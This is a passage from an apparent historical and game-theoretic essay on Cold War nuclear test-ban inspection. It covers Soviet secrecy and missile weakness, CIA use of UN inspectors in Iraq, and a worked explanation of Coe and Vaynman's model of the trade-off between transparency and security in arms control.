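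A seismologist might have seen things that a photograph missed, such as what a shed contained or whether a base was in use. Finkelstein pointed out that inspection lets a government check what it has heard from other sources. The government can also act on a violation without revealing those sources, because it can cite the inspectors instead. An intelligence service could gain these advantages from a visit even if the inspectors were honest.

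Soviet leaders could not be sure how much the Americans knew, so they could not tell what was safe to let inspectors see. They may have worried less about revealing the location of their bases than the size of their forces. On 28 March 1962, the day before Kennedy's statement, the National Security Council discussed the Geneva talks. The State Department's *Memorandum of NSC Discussion, March 28* records an impression, drawn from public and private statements, that Soviet arms strength "may be less than we think." One of the clues was an objection that a 30 per cent cut would create an imbalance because American forces were larger. Washington had learned this through the negotiations, and a team looking for a tunnel in the Pamirs would have had much less chance of learning it.

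### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

The best evidence that a government can misuse international inspection comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), which relies largely on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, describes how the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with opposition groups and coup plotters. The United States was then trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him.

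Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at places connected with Saddam's personal safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so the inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them, and a visit could show how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office posed the same problem more acutely, because it was responsible for both concealing Iraq's weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

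Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq resisted the most intrusive inspections because it feared how the United States would use them, not because it had weapons to hide. This is persuasive for the later years, because American investigators found after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. It is less persuasive for the early 1990s, when Iraq was hiding most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear one. A single office guarded both weapons secrets and information the United States could use against Iraq, so outsiders could not tell which it was protecting when inspectors were refused entry. High-level American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign of guilt, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the war.

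The inspectors in Iraq had to search the places Saddam relied on to stay alive. Khrushchev would not have faced that problem, because a seismic team would have had no reason to enter the Kremlin. But Iraq weakens the Western assurance that international control would prevent spying, since the inspectors there worked for the United Nations and the CIA still got in. An international test-ban commission would also have needed staff from the countries that knew most about nuclear testing, and Fisk's panel already assumed that intelligence could guide its searches. Soviet escorts would have made a spy's work harder, but they could not have stopped him from remembering what he saw.

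Iranian officials made a related accusation in June 2025, the month Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. They said the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited those sites, had passed confidential information to Israel, including scientists' names. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. The attacks do not show where Israel got its information. Israeli agents had taken much of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and the agency's regular reports to its member governments described the main sites. To prove a leak, Iran would need to show that Israel knew something it could have learned only from the inspectors. The case against the CIA in Iraq is stronger because it rests on what American officers did inside the teams, not on an inference from a later attack.

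### Which complaint fits a test-ban team

Soviet officials made four complaints under the word "espionage," and the one about collateral information has the best support. Scoville expected inspection to produce such information, and a proper search for a hidden test could hardly avoid producing some. The visiting teams of 1962 would probably have gathered only a small amount. The control posts were a larger risk because they had permanent foreign staff, though Soviet officials could choose where to put them.

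Intelligence officers could have posed as inspectors, as the Soviets complained. Iraq shows that having an international organisation run the inspections does not prevent this, and Scoville was plainly interested in covert collection. But his paper falls short of a plan to put spies on test-ban teams, and a spy would have been poorly placed to collect intelligence while travelling with Soviet escorts to a site determined by the location of an earthquake.

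Whether Khrushchev's complaint about timing was valid depends on whether the one about collateral information was, and in most earthquake zones inspectors would have learned very little about Soviet forces. The complaint about foreign authority was true regardless of what inspectors learned, and escorts or Soviet aircraft could not have changed that.

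## Why secrecy was worth more to a weaker, closed state

The third premise of the Soviet objection was that disclosure would hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States, even if each side's inspectors saw the same amount. This could be true because the Soviet Union had far fewer weapons that could reach its rival, and because its government concealed the kinds of military and economic facts that American newspapers published about the United States. Weakness and secrecy are separate conditions, though, and inspectors would learn different things in a weak but open country than in a strong but closed one.

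### How few missiles there were

The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to North America, in August 1957. By that autumn Khrushchev was calling the ICBM the "absolute weapon," and in January 1960 he told the Soviet legislature that his forces could wipe any attacker off the face of the earth. *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy* (Gallagher and Southard, 1960), which collected his statements for the CIA, took "the rapid growth of Soviet ICBM capabilities" as its starting point. Many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

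The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer, writes in *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass* (1999) that in 1956 the country was building only one type of ballistic missile and had 426 nuclear warheads. He puts American nuclear superiority at almost eleven to one. His father did not try to match the United States weapon for weapon, because he wanted the money for housing and farming and thought the race would ruin the country. Instead, he stopped building a surface fleet, held back the bomber force and bluffed about the country's strength. On a visit to England in April 1956, he asked his hosts how many warheads it would take to wipe out their island, and when they fell silent, he cheerfully gave them a number.

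Secrecy made this policy affordable. A government can pretend to have a hundred missiles when it has four only if nobody can count them, and Khrushchev was spared the expense of building the missiles the Americans imagined he had. In January 1960 he announced a large cut in the armed forces, arguing that the new weapons made it safe, although he had very few missiles that could reach the United States. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) shows that American intelligence agencies still traced Soviet military policy to that plan three years later.

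The Americans took some time to find out how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had. In June 1961 their intelligence agencies estimated that it had 50 to 100 operational launchers. The first film from the Corona satellites had already covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, and during the summer of 1961 the satellites photographed many of the areas where analysts had suspected missile bases. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even this was probably too high, since the Soviet Union seems to have had four operational ICBM pads at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, besides those at its test range in Kazakhstan.

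Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made the new assessment public on 21 October 1961 in a speech to businessmen in Virginia. He said that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States would still have at least as much nuclear force as the Soviet Union could use in that attack. He did not mention satellites, but he said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that the United States had to take Soviet boasts at face value.

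Sergei Khrushchev gives the most direct account of his father's fears. He writes that Nikita Khrushchev rejected Open Skies because American flights would have revealed "how much weaker we were than they," which might have prompted a preventive strike, and that he went on opposing inspections for the same reason. Sergei wrote this more than 35 years after the test-ban talks and does not say when his father told him. But it fits what Nikita Khrushchev said at the time. At the Communist Party congress of January 1959, he complained of American generals and statesmen who thought, correctly, that the Soviet Union had only a few ICBMs, and he warned anyone tempted "to use this propitious moment for starting a war."

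Khrushchev did not always sound worried about an American attack. In autumn 1958 he told an American visitor that the United States couldn't start a war under its system of government, and Gallagher and Southard concluded that he thought an attack improbable. He could still have wanted to avoid making one more tempting. The fear of attack also had some basis, since American planning for nuclear war in September 1961, with the Berlin crisis unresolved, included the question of whether the United States might wish to strike first.

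Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, also thought that Khrushchev was hiding weakness. He spent five hours with Khrushchev on 25 July 1962, and his telegrams about the talks appear in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In Copenhagen on 28 July, on his way home from Moscow, he wrote that Khrushchev would accept no more than one or two test-ban inspections a year "and probably none." He thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans were looking for his missile bases, but probably cared even more about hiding his "relative weakness."

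One exchange from the talks supports Thompson's reading. He pointed out that the first stage of the American disarmament plan would leave the Soviet Union with 70 per cent of its missiles. Khrushchev answered that the Americans would have to know the total to know what a 30 per cent cut was. Thompson said they could do this without inspecting every missile, but Khrushchev dismissed the argument.

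The dates don't fit this explanation well, though. By July 1962 Gilpatric had already said publicly that the Soviet Union was behind, so keeping inspectors out could no longer hide that from Washington. Moscow accepted inspection in principle between 1958 and the autumn of 1961, when the secret was worth most, and withdrew its acceptance five weeks after Gilpatric's speech. If Khrushchev had refused inspectors only to hide how few missiles he had, he should have refused them before the speech.

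Part of the answer may be that the three visits a year Moscow was offering in 1961 could never have produced a count of its missiles, so the offer risked little. The speech also left some uncertainty. The estimate of 10 to 25 launchers was wide, and someone on the ground might have narrowed it. Still, weakness explains Soviet leaders' dislike of inspection much better than their rejection of it in November 1961.

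Khrushchev was meanwhile trying to make up for the weakness, and in May 1962 he decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, describes this in Time's *Breaking with Moscow* as a way to get a "cheap" nuclear deterrent that would threaten New York and Washington. When Khrushchev talked to Thompson about secrecy that July, he was planning a missile deployment that depended on it.

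### Where the missiles stood

A rival who knows how many missiles a country has can judge whether an attack is worth considering, but to carry it out he also has to know where they are. Khrushchev recalls in his memoirs that talks with Sergei Korolyov, who designed the first Soviet ICBM, made him fear that an enemy could destroy the missile before it left the ground. It stood on a launch pad like "a huge tabletop," which planes or satellites could easily spot. Khrushchev, who had been a coal miner and had supervised work on the Moscow metro, suggested putting the missiles in covered shafts, but the engineers told him it wouldn't work. A year or more later, his son read in an American journal that the United States was doing this, and Khrushchev ordered the work to begin.

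Khrushchev tells this story himself, and it flatters him. Edward Crankshaw, in his foreword to *Khrushchev Remembers* (1974), warned readers to expect evasions and downright lies, and valued the memoirs more for the state of mind they revealed than for their facts. Khrushchev may not have invented the Soviet silo, but there is little reason to doubt that the exposed launch pads worried him.

The fewer launchers a state has, the more it matters if an enemy learns where one of them is. Suppose an attacker must find every launcher to escape retaliation, and has a 0.9 chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. The chance of finding all *n* launchers is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 66 per cent for 4 launchers and less than one in a billion for 200.

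Now suppose that inspectors bring back enough extra information to raise the chance of finding each launcher from 0.9 to 0.95.

| Launchers | Chance of finding all, at 0.9 each | Chance of finding all, at 0.95 each | Average number missed, at 0.9 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 0.4 |
| 13 | 25% | 51% | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 5 |
| 200 | about 1 in 1.4 billion | about 1 in 28,500 | 20 |

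The extra information adds about 16 percentage points to the attacker's chances against 4 launchers and 26 points against 13, but makes no practical difference against 200. The gain is greatest at about 13 launchers with these figures, because an attacker facing only 4 already has good odds. The Soviet ICBM force of 1961 and 1962 was roughly the size at which hiding locations helps most. The United States had hundreds of bombers, a growing number of missiles on land and more in submarines. A Soviet inspector who found another American base would have brought Moscow no closer to a disarming strike, so the third premise holds on this point.

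Keeping the total secret also protects launchers that the enemy has already found. An attacker who has located four launchers can't tell whether he has found them all unless he knows there are only four. Khrushchev encouraged this doubt in the January 1960 speech that Gallagher and Southard analysed, saying that the Soviet Union had duplicated and triplicated its missile sites so that it could fire from reserve positions if an attack knocked some out.

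An attacker that finds a launcher must still destroy it. Leitenberg (2026) lists other factors that decide whether an attack on nuclear forces succeeds, including the accuracy and explosive power of the attacker's weapons, how well the defender has hardened or dispersed its own, and whether the defender fires on warning or waits out the attack. The Soviet ICBMs of 1961 did badly on most of these counts, since they stood in the open on unhardened pads and took hours to prepare for launch. But the Soviet Union also had bombers, and many shorter-range missiles that could have devastated Western Europe. Attacking on a 66 per cent chance would have been reckless, because even a perfect strike on the ICBMs would not have spared America's allies.

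Some American officials saw that inspection could make an attack more tempting. In October 1958, in staff discussions about inspection as a safeguard against surprise attack, someone suggested that information from inspections could make the balance between the two sides less stable. This concerned inspectors at military bases, but a team investigating an earthquake in the Pamirs would have changed the 0.9 in the illustration little, if at all.

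### What visitors learn in a closed country

Inspectors learn more in a closed country because they know less about it when they arrive. The CIA classed the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China as "denied areas," police states that severely restricted internal movement and contact with foreigners. The West could not learn what it needed to know about their weapons through traditional espionage.

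American intelligence agencies had to work to establish even the size of the Soviet armed forces. On 14 January 1960 Khrushchev announced that they had 3,623,000 members. According to the Office of the Historian's *Strength of the Armed Forces of the USSR*, the agencies reviewed their evidence and concluded that he was substantially correct, but they could not say with confidence which command some units belonged to. A Soviet analyst could look up the equivalent American figure, and Khrushchev's son had learned about American missile silos from a journal.

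In May 1951 the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* examined which side would gain more if the United States and the Soviet Union declared all their forces and weapons, including atomic ones, and admitted inspectors to check the declarations in phases. Because the Soviet Union already had "far more information on the US than vice-versa," the agency thought the early phases could be arranged so that the United States learned more of value.

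According to Coe and Vaynman's reading of the estimate, each side's inspectors would incidentally learn about the other's economic conditions, weapons quality, training standards and equipment maintenance. The CIA expected the United States to gain relatively more of this collateral information because Soviet society was closed.

The agency was less confident about the later phases because it saw a growing danger, as inspection went deeper, that the Soviet Union would get the more valuable information. Detailed inspection of atomic research, for example, would let the Soviet side "gain heavily," since it then knew little about that work. The CIA recommended that inspectors count weapons and check their types and sizes but stay away from technical specifications. It wanted to exclude manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons because these were the measure of American technological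 superiority. It doubted that anyone could enforce these limits in practice, and it assumed that Moscow would act in bad faith.

The estimate complicates the third premise, because it suggests that secrecy was not worth more to the weaker state in every field. Letting outsiders count forces or simply look around would have hurt the Soviet Union more, but the United States had more to lose from outsiders who studied how its weapons worked. For a test ban, though, the early phases of the CIA's scheme are the better comparison, because a team looking for a tunnel would see roads, vehicles and soldiers but have no reason to examine blueprints. By the CIA's reasoning, the Americans would have learned more from such visits than the Soviets would.

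Twelve years later, American officials again listed what Moscow stood to lose. Coe and Vaynman quote a top-secret paper for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, written for a meeting at Camp David in December 1963, four months after the limited test ban treaty was signed. The first item was Soviet military vulnerability. According to the paper, access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information" and so presumably improve American ability to strike Soviet nuclear forces. American analysts were now privately making an argument that Soviet officials had made for years.

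The second Soviet concern in the paper was political. Soviet leaders had a "fundamental objection" to any other source of authority on their territory, especially one they would not directly control and that was meant to limit their government. An American president was used to such limits from courts, a legislature and a press. The Soviet leadership allowed nothing of the kind, so foreign officials with a right to travel and ask questions would have been new to it. The objection would have been just as strong if the Soviet Union had been ahead in missiles.

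A closed government also hides things from its own people. Coe and Vaynman include among its secrets the state of the economy, the extent of corruption, and dissension within the army or the bureaucracy. This information could help domestic opponents even though it would not help a bomber crew find a target. Saddam Hussein feared giving his opponents such help when inspectors asked to see his palaces.

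The Soviet Union's closedness seems to have contributed to its resistance to inspection independently of its weakness. By the end of the 1970s it had at least as many nuclear weapons as the United States, yet according to Coe and Vaynman it did not accept an agreement with inspections on its own territory until the late 1980s. If weakness had been the only cause, the resistance should have faded as the Soviet Union caught up, although habit may account for some of the delay.

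### Britain's empty cupboard

Britain between the world wars was weak but open, with a free press and a parliament that voted the military budget. It still refused inspection when governments discussed general limits on armaments. France insisted on inspectors because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained militarily inferior.

Coe and Vaynman found the British reasons in Cabinet papers of 1932 and 1933. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover the country's stocks of war material, some of which had "dwindled to a dangerously low level." The First Lord of the Admiralty, the navy minister, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard." Britain could tolerate these shortages only as long as other countries did not know about them.

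The British were as worried about an ally as about an enemy. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked. Inspection would have shown the French that Britain had very little to send, and the guarantee would have lost its value. Khrushchev may have had a similar worry, since the allies who depended on Soviet protection had heard the same boasts as the Americans. But the surviving evidence about his motives concerns an American attack.

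Weakness can be enough to make a government refuse inspectors, and an open society can keep a particular secret if it is small enough. Britain had a small one to hide, the state of its storehouses. Anyone could find out how many battleships it had, and the Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to check the number because battleships could not be built unnoticed. The naval treaties of the period limited large warships without any inspection. The Soviet Union, however, closed whole districts to foreigners, so inspectors could have come across something secret almost anywhere.

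Even the United States, which was rich and open, had doubts about inspection. Coe and Vaynman quote an American judgment from the same period that inspection visits "would lose us more by the information we might give out." One worry was that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. Even a strong country will want to keep a likely attacker from inspecting its weak outposts.

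### What secrecy cost its owner

Secrecy could also harm the state that relied on it, as Thompson told Khrushchev in July 1962. He said the Soviet obsession with secrecy rested on an outmoded analysis, and that any advantage it gave was a "wasting asset," one that loses value with time. He cited Telstar, a satellite launched two weeks earlier, as evidence that the world was shrinking. It was a weak example because Telstar relayed television pictures and telephone calls and could not photograph a missile base. The Corona satellites would have been much better evidence, but they were secret.

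Thompson also argued that people naturally fear the unknown, and that Soviet secrecy had led the American military "to prepare to meet threats which might not exist." The missile gap is the obvious example. In his first months in office, Kennedy sped up production of Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles while his intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had dozens of ICBM launchers. Secrecy can't explain the whole build-up, since the United States kept building after the estimate fell. But by hiding how few missiles he had while boasting about them, Khrushchev probably helped bring about the larger American force that left him further behind.

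Soviet secrecy also kept military information from Soviet officers. Khrushchev recalls attending a map exercise with the Black Sea Fleet in the 1950s. A commander was confidently describing how he had sunk one enemy ship after another when Khrushchev interrupted to ask about the missiles that enemy aircraft would be firing at him. The Soviet Union had missile-launching planes of its own, but the commander had never heard of them because the information was classified. The leaders then decided to stop keeping everything secret from their own commanders.

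According to the Office of the Historian, Khrushchev conceded to Thompson that the Soviet side might give secrecy too much importance, but he thought the American military was obsessed with acquiring ever more information. He said the Americans wanted to know where his rocket bases were, but that these, like anything else, could be camouflaged. He was now more concerned about outer space than about planes, but he thought it was always possible to hide the essentials. His own people had shown him photographs, which Thompson took to be from satellites, of airfields and factories. Khrushchev said one could see the aircraft and the factories, but not what the aircraft were for or what the factories made.

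He was soon proved wrong about missile bases when, in October 1962, an American plane photographed the sites he was building in Cuba. An American estimate published by the Office of the Historian identified 18 Soviet ICBM launching complexes and put the number of operational launchers on 1 October 1963 at between 105 and 120. Two years earlier, the top of the American range had been two and a half times the bottom.

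Khrushchev's point about factories was better, and it helps explain why he could still worry about inspectors, who might see what a photograph missed. But he was not consistent. When Thompson raised the American proposal to inspect by zones, Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans knew where they were, which, if true, left little to camouflage.

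In his telegram from Copenhagen, Thompson suggested that telling Khrushchev about American intelligence capabilities, once the Berlin crisis had passed, might bring progress on general disarmament. If Khrushchev learned that his secret was already out, he would have less reason to defend it. But Washington kept its satellites as secret as Moscow kept its missiles, so he had to guess how much the Americans could see.

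Soviet missiles were also coming to depend less on secrecy. The estimate of October 1963 counted about 220 launchers at various stages of construction, and about 20 of the operational ones were in hardened silos. An attacker with a 0.9 chance of finding each of 105 launchers has about one chance in 64,000 of finding them all. Finding them would not have been enough to destroy them, either. The Department of Defense's *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* concluded that even a substantially larger American missile force could not reliably destroy well-hardened, dispersed Soviet launchers. Secrecy had mattered most when the missiles were few and stood in the open, which was during the years of the test-ban talks.

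## A formal model of the trade-off between transparency and security

Rival states spend heavily on weapons to improve their position against each other, though they could in principle agree on the same result and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret, but a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why allowing inspection is so harmful to the inspected state. They answer with a mathematical model, published online in December 2019, of the transparency–security trade-off, in which a state must show enough to prove compliance without showing so much that its rival gains a military advantage.

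### The game in words

Two states, A and B, are dividing something they both want, such as territory or influence. B may arm, and A watches whether it does. In the test-ban talks, A would be the United States, B would be the Soviet Union, and arming would mean conducting a programme of secret underground tests.

In each period A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. Conflict covers any costly response to B's arming, from invasion or support for a coup to sanctions or an arms race. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. Rejecting the offer starts a conflict. If B accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. An attempt costs something and may fail, in which case B can try again in the next period. If it succeeds, everyone finds out at once. If it fails, A has some chance of detecting it, and a better chance with inspectors present.

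B would do better in a conflict if it were armed, so A would have to offer it more. This gives B a reason to arm and A a reason to fight before B succeeds. Under an agreement, A gives B a larger share in return for staying unarmed, and withdraws it if it catches B cheating. If the agreement includes inspection, B faces the added risk that inspectors may bring home collateral information that would help A in a conflict.

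Without an agreement, B keeps inspectors out even though A knows that B is trying to arm, because inspectors could learn things that would help A fight. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that a state plans to cheat, since a state whose plans were already known would also refuse.

### The conditions for an agreement

The table gives the quantities in the model, in slightly simpler notation than the original, with invented numbers for a worked example.

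| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
| T = 1/(1 − δ) | Total value in dispute over all periods, at 1 per period | 10 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.05 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that failed | 0.2 from outside |
| *a*, *b* | What A and B get if there is no agreement | 6 and 2 |
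| *a*′, *b*′ | What A and B get from conflict once inspectors are inside B | Depends on what they learn |
| N | What B gets from conflict once it is armed | 7 |

In this example, *a* and *b* are the values of conflict to each side, because the absence of an agreement leads straight to conflict. B could expect about 4.32 from arming in peace, even if A gave it nothing in the meantime, and A can get 6 by fighting. Peace without an agreement can't satisfy both, because these amounts add up to 10.32 and only 9.82 remains after the expected cost of B's attempts to arm. Conflict destroys 2 and leaves them with 8 between them. An agreement would save that 2, which A can use to reward B for staying unarmed.

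An agreement without inspection is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)](T − *a* − *b*) ≥ δλ(N − *b*) − k.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times what B would gain from being armed, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what B risks. The term T − *a* − *b* equals 2, the amount the agreement saves and the most A can offer as a reward. B loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The expression in square brackets is the chance that B loses the reward.

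If the chance of detection from outside is 0.2, B risks 0.9 × 0.36 × 2, or about 0.65, by cheating. Its temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.05, or 0.85. Because the temptation exceeds the risk, B would cheat, and A knows this, so there is no agreement. The risk and the temptation are equal when the chance of detection, τ, reaches 0.34, so A needs inspectors only to raise τ to that level.

An agreement with inspection has to meet two conditions. If the inspectors' discoveries would make conflict more attractive to A than having no agreement, the first condition becomes

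δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)](T − *a*′ − *b*′) ≥ δλ(N − *b*′) − k.

This is the earlier condition with a higher τ and with the values of conflict after inspectors have been at work. It sets a minimum level of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The second condition sets a maximum, the security requirement:

1 + δ*a*′ + δ[λN + (1 − λ)*b*] − k ≤ T.

B can always expel the inspectors and try to arm openly. In the example this is worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2) − 0.05, or 2.65. The rewards of an agreement start one period later, so B's share has to be worth 2.65/0.9, or about 2.94, to keep it from doing this. That leaves at most 7.06 of the 10 for A. If inspectors learn so much that conflict becomes worth more than 7.06 to A, no division can satisfy both states. (The 1 in the formula is the current period's value, which they have already divided when B makes this choice.)

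### An open state and a closed one

Suppose each unit of added detection makes conflict worth *s* more to A and *s* less to B. If *s* is 5, raising detection from 0.2 to 0.3 makes conflict worth 0.5 more to A and 0.5 less to B.

| *s* | Least detection that deters B | Most detection B can safely allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | No limit | Yes |
| 1 | 0.36 | No limit | Yes |
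| 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.46 | No |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.41 | No |

The maximum falls as *s* rises because it takes less inspection to make an attack worth more than 7.06 to A. The minimum rises because A will concede less to B under the agreement when it could do better by fighting, and a smaller reward makes cheating more attractive to B. The two limits cross when *s* is about 3.9, and beyond that no level of inspection works.

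The values *s* = 1 and *s* = 5 can represent an open state and a closed one. Coe and Vaynman add that ownership of the sites matters, since inspecting a civilian firm's plant would reveal less about a country's defences than inspecting one the army runs.

*s* also depends on what the treaty bans. Inspectors checking a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb, would visit a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they would need access to many military bases, where the work could pass for ordinary explosives testing. An international inspectorate that reported only violations would reduce *s* to zero, but the host would have to trust it, which would be difficult after the CIA penetrated the teams in Iraq.

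In the basic version of the model, only B arms and only B admits inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also work out a version in which both states arm and admit inspectors. In that version, a severe trade-off between transparency and security for either state is enough to prevent an agreement, so an offer of equal access would not have answered the Soviet objection.

The Soviet objection had four premises. The first three were that inspectors would learn extra things, that these would help an attacker, and that the Soviet Union had more to lose. Together they mean that *s* was high for the Soviet Union. The fourth was that outside instruments were enough, which means that τ was already above the minimum without inspectors. If all four were true, an agreement without inspection was possible, and the American demand for visits was an obstacle to it. If the first three were true and the fourth was false,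 no agreement was possible, and neither government was to blame for failing to reach one.

### Why an agreement is always possible without the trade-off

Surprisingly, if inspection in the model reveals nothing useful except whether B is arming, some level of imperfect inspection always makes an agreement possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

In the example, suppose that being armed is worth 9.9 to B, nearly everything in dispute. With *s* at zero, an agreement then needs a detection probability of about 0.70, twice as much as before but still well short of certainty. Since inspection does B no harm, B can allow that much. Coe and Vaynman explain the result by imagining perfect inspection. If B cheats, A knows immediately and can respond as it would have without an agreement. A's response may be slow and weak, but the agreement hasn't made it any slower or weaker. Both sides keep the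 military position they would have had anyway and save the cost of the contest.

The result depends on A being able to react before B has got very far. Coe and Vaynman assume that each period is short, so that one attempt has only a small chance of success. In the example, with N back at 7, an agreement fails if that chance is above about 0.41, even with perfect detection and no trade-off. B will then try to arm even though A will see it, because B is likely enough to succeed before A responds. For a test ban the assumption seems safe, because a single secret explosion would not have changed the balance between the superpowers. It would be less safe for a weapon that a state could finish in one quick effort.

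If the result holds, fear of cheating can't fully explain why arms control fails, because more inspection would remove that fear. States must have another reason to refuse more inspection. Coe and Vaynman conclude that in most cases the reason is the danger of what else inspectors would learn.

### What the test-ban talks do to the assumptions

The 1963 treaty looks like good evidence for the model, since it banned the tests that each side could detect from outside but not the ones that seemed to need inspectors.

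But the model gives this result only if *s* was high, and an American target planner would have learned very little from a few escorted visits a year. With a low *s*, the two governments should have been able to reach an agreement with inspection, but they didn't. Either Soviet leaders overestimated the danger, or something outside the model prevented an agreement.

The first possibility conflicts with the model's assumption that both states know every quantity in the table and that the only thing hidden from A is whether B is currently trying to arm. In Geneva the two sides' seismologists could not agree on τ, and Moscow could only guess at *s* because it didn't know how much the Americans had already learned from their satellites.

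Mistakes about these quantities alone can prevent an agreement. Suppose A believes being armed is worth 9 to B when it is worth 7. Even with no trade-off, A will then insist on detection of 0.59, while B knows that 0.34 would deter it and wonders what the extra inspection is for. Dobrynin had this kind of suspicion about the American demand for visits.

A mistake in the other direction would leave A exposed. A detection probability of 0.34 is enough to deter B if A has judged B's payoffs correctly, but if A is wrong and B cheats, the violation will go undetected about two times in three. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of agreements to restrain AI development, has the same gap between deterring a violation and being likely to catch one. In its central example, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per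 cent of the time. An American senator who asked whether inspectors would catch a secret test was applying a much higher standard than deterrence requires.

The model also leaves out false alarms, so A may miss an attempt to arm but never sees one that isn't there. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a high rate would make agreements harder because A might punish an innocent B. In the test-ban talks, though, false alarms were the main reason for having inspectors. A visit that found an ordinary earthquake would have cleared the Soviet Union of suspicion. B gets no such benefit in the model, which probably makes inspection look somewhat worse for an honest host than it is.

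Both states must also think that conflict is very destructive. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before they can usefully discuss verification, and that it took the Cuban missile crisis to make the danger of nuclear war clear. In the model, if conflict destroys 1 instead of 2, leaving A with 6.5 and B with 2.5, the detection needed without any trade-off rises from 0.34 to 0.81. Governments that see little harm in an arms race have little to reward each other with, so they need nearly perfect inspection. Khrushchev's renewed offer of inspections two months after the crisis fits this, though he offered no more visits than he had in 1961.

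In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman, who helped create the model, drops its assumption that each state knows the other's incentives. Vaynman collects about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes an agreement more likely. In this account, a government that is sure its rival would cheat will not sign an agreement. If a new leader or a domestic crisis in the rival state makes the government less sure, an agreement with extensive monitoring becomes worth the risk. The new leader need not be a reformer, because doubt about the earlier judgement is enough.

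The test-ban talks don't fit Vaynman's claim about upheaval especially well. A new American president took office in January 1961, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union had withdrawn its acceptance of inspection. But Vaynman claims only that upheaval helps on average, so one poorly fitting case is weak evidence against the claim.

### Who decides how much inspection is enough

The model treats each state as a single player with clear goals. Neither government in the test-ban talks was like that, and the political scientist Nancy Gallagher built her account of the talks around this fact. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) argues that earlier writers were wrong to treat the politics of verification as a by-product of other disputes. Judging whether a rival is cooperating is itself a political problem. No measurement of earthquakes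 can settle how much certainty is enough, and people answer that question according to the outcome they want.

She finds that governments agree on verification when the important players, at home and abroad, want a treaty and think the drawbacks of workable checks are acceptable. She gives two reasons for failure. The first, which is close to the trade-off between transparency and security, is that the superpowers relied on adversarial forms of verification, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy. The second is that players who did not want serious arms control deliberately made verification harder to design. Washington had given verification as the obstacle for decades, but her history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a comprehensive test ban was not an American priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified.

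*The politics of verification*, a 1993 article with the same title as Krass's study, reaches a similar judgement about later negotiations on test limits. It accuses opponents of a ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then presenting them as a fatal flaw in seismology. It argues that adequate verification was feasible and that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several American administrations.

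Coe and Vaynman reply that these domestic disputes matter only because of the trade-off between transparency and security. In their view, hawks and doves disagreed about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much harm cheating would do. If inspection had carried no security risk, the two governments could have ended the dispute by adopting whatever level of inspection satisfied the most suspicious faction.

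Suppose a dove believes that being armed is worth 7 to B, and a hawk believes that it is worth 9. When *s* is zero, the hawk wants detection of 0.59 and B can grant it, so their disagreement does not prevent a treaty. When *s* is 5, even the dove demands more than B can allow, so there is no treaty whichever view prevails in Washington. When *s* is 3, the dove needs 0.42, the hawk needs 0.82, and on the dove's figures B can allow 0.55. Whether there is a treaty then depends on which of them A's government has to satisfy, so neither domestic politics nor the trade-off is enough to explain the outcome without the other.

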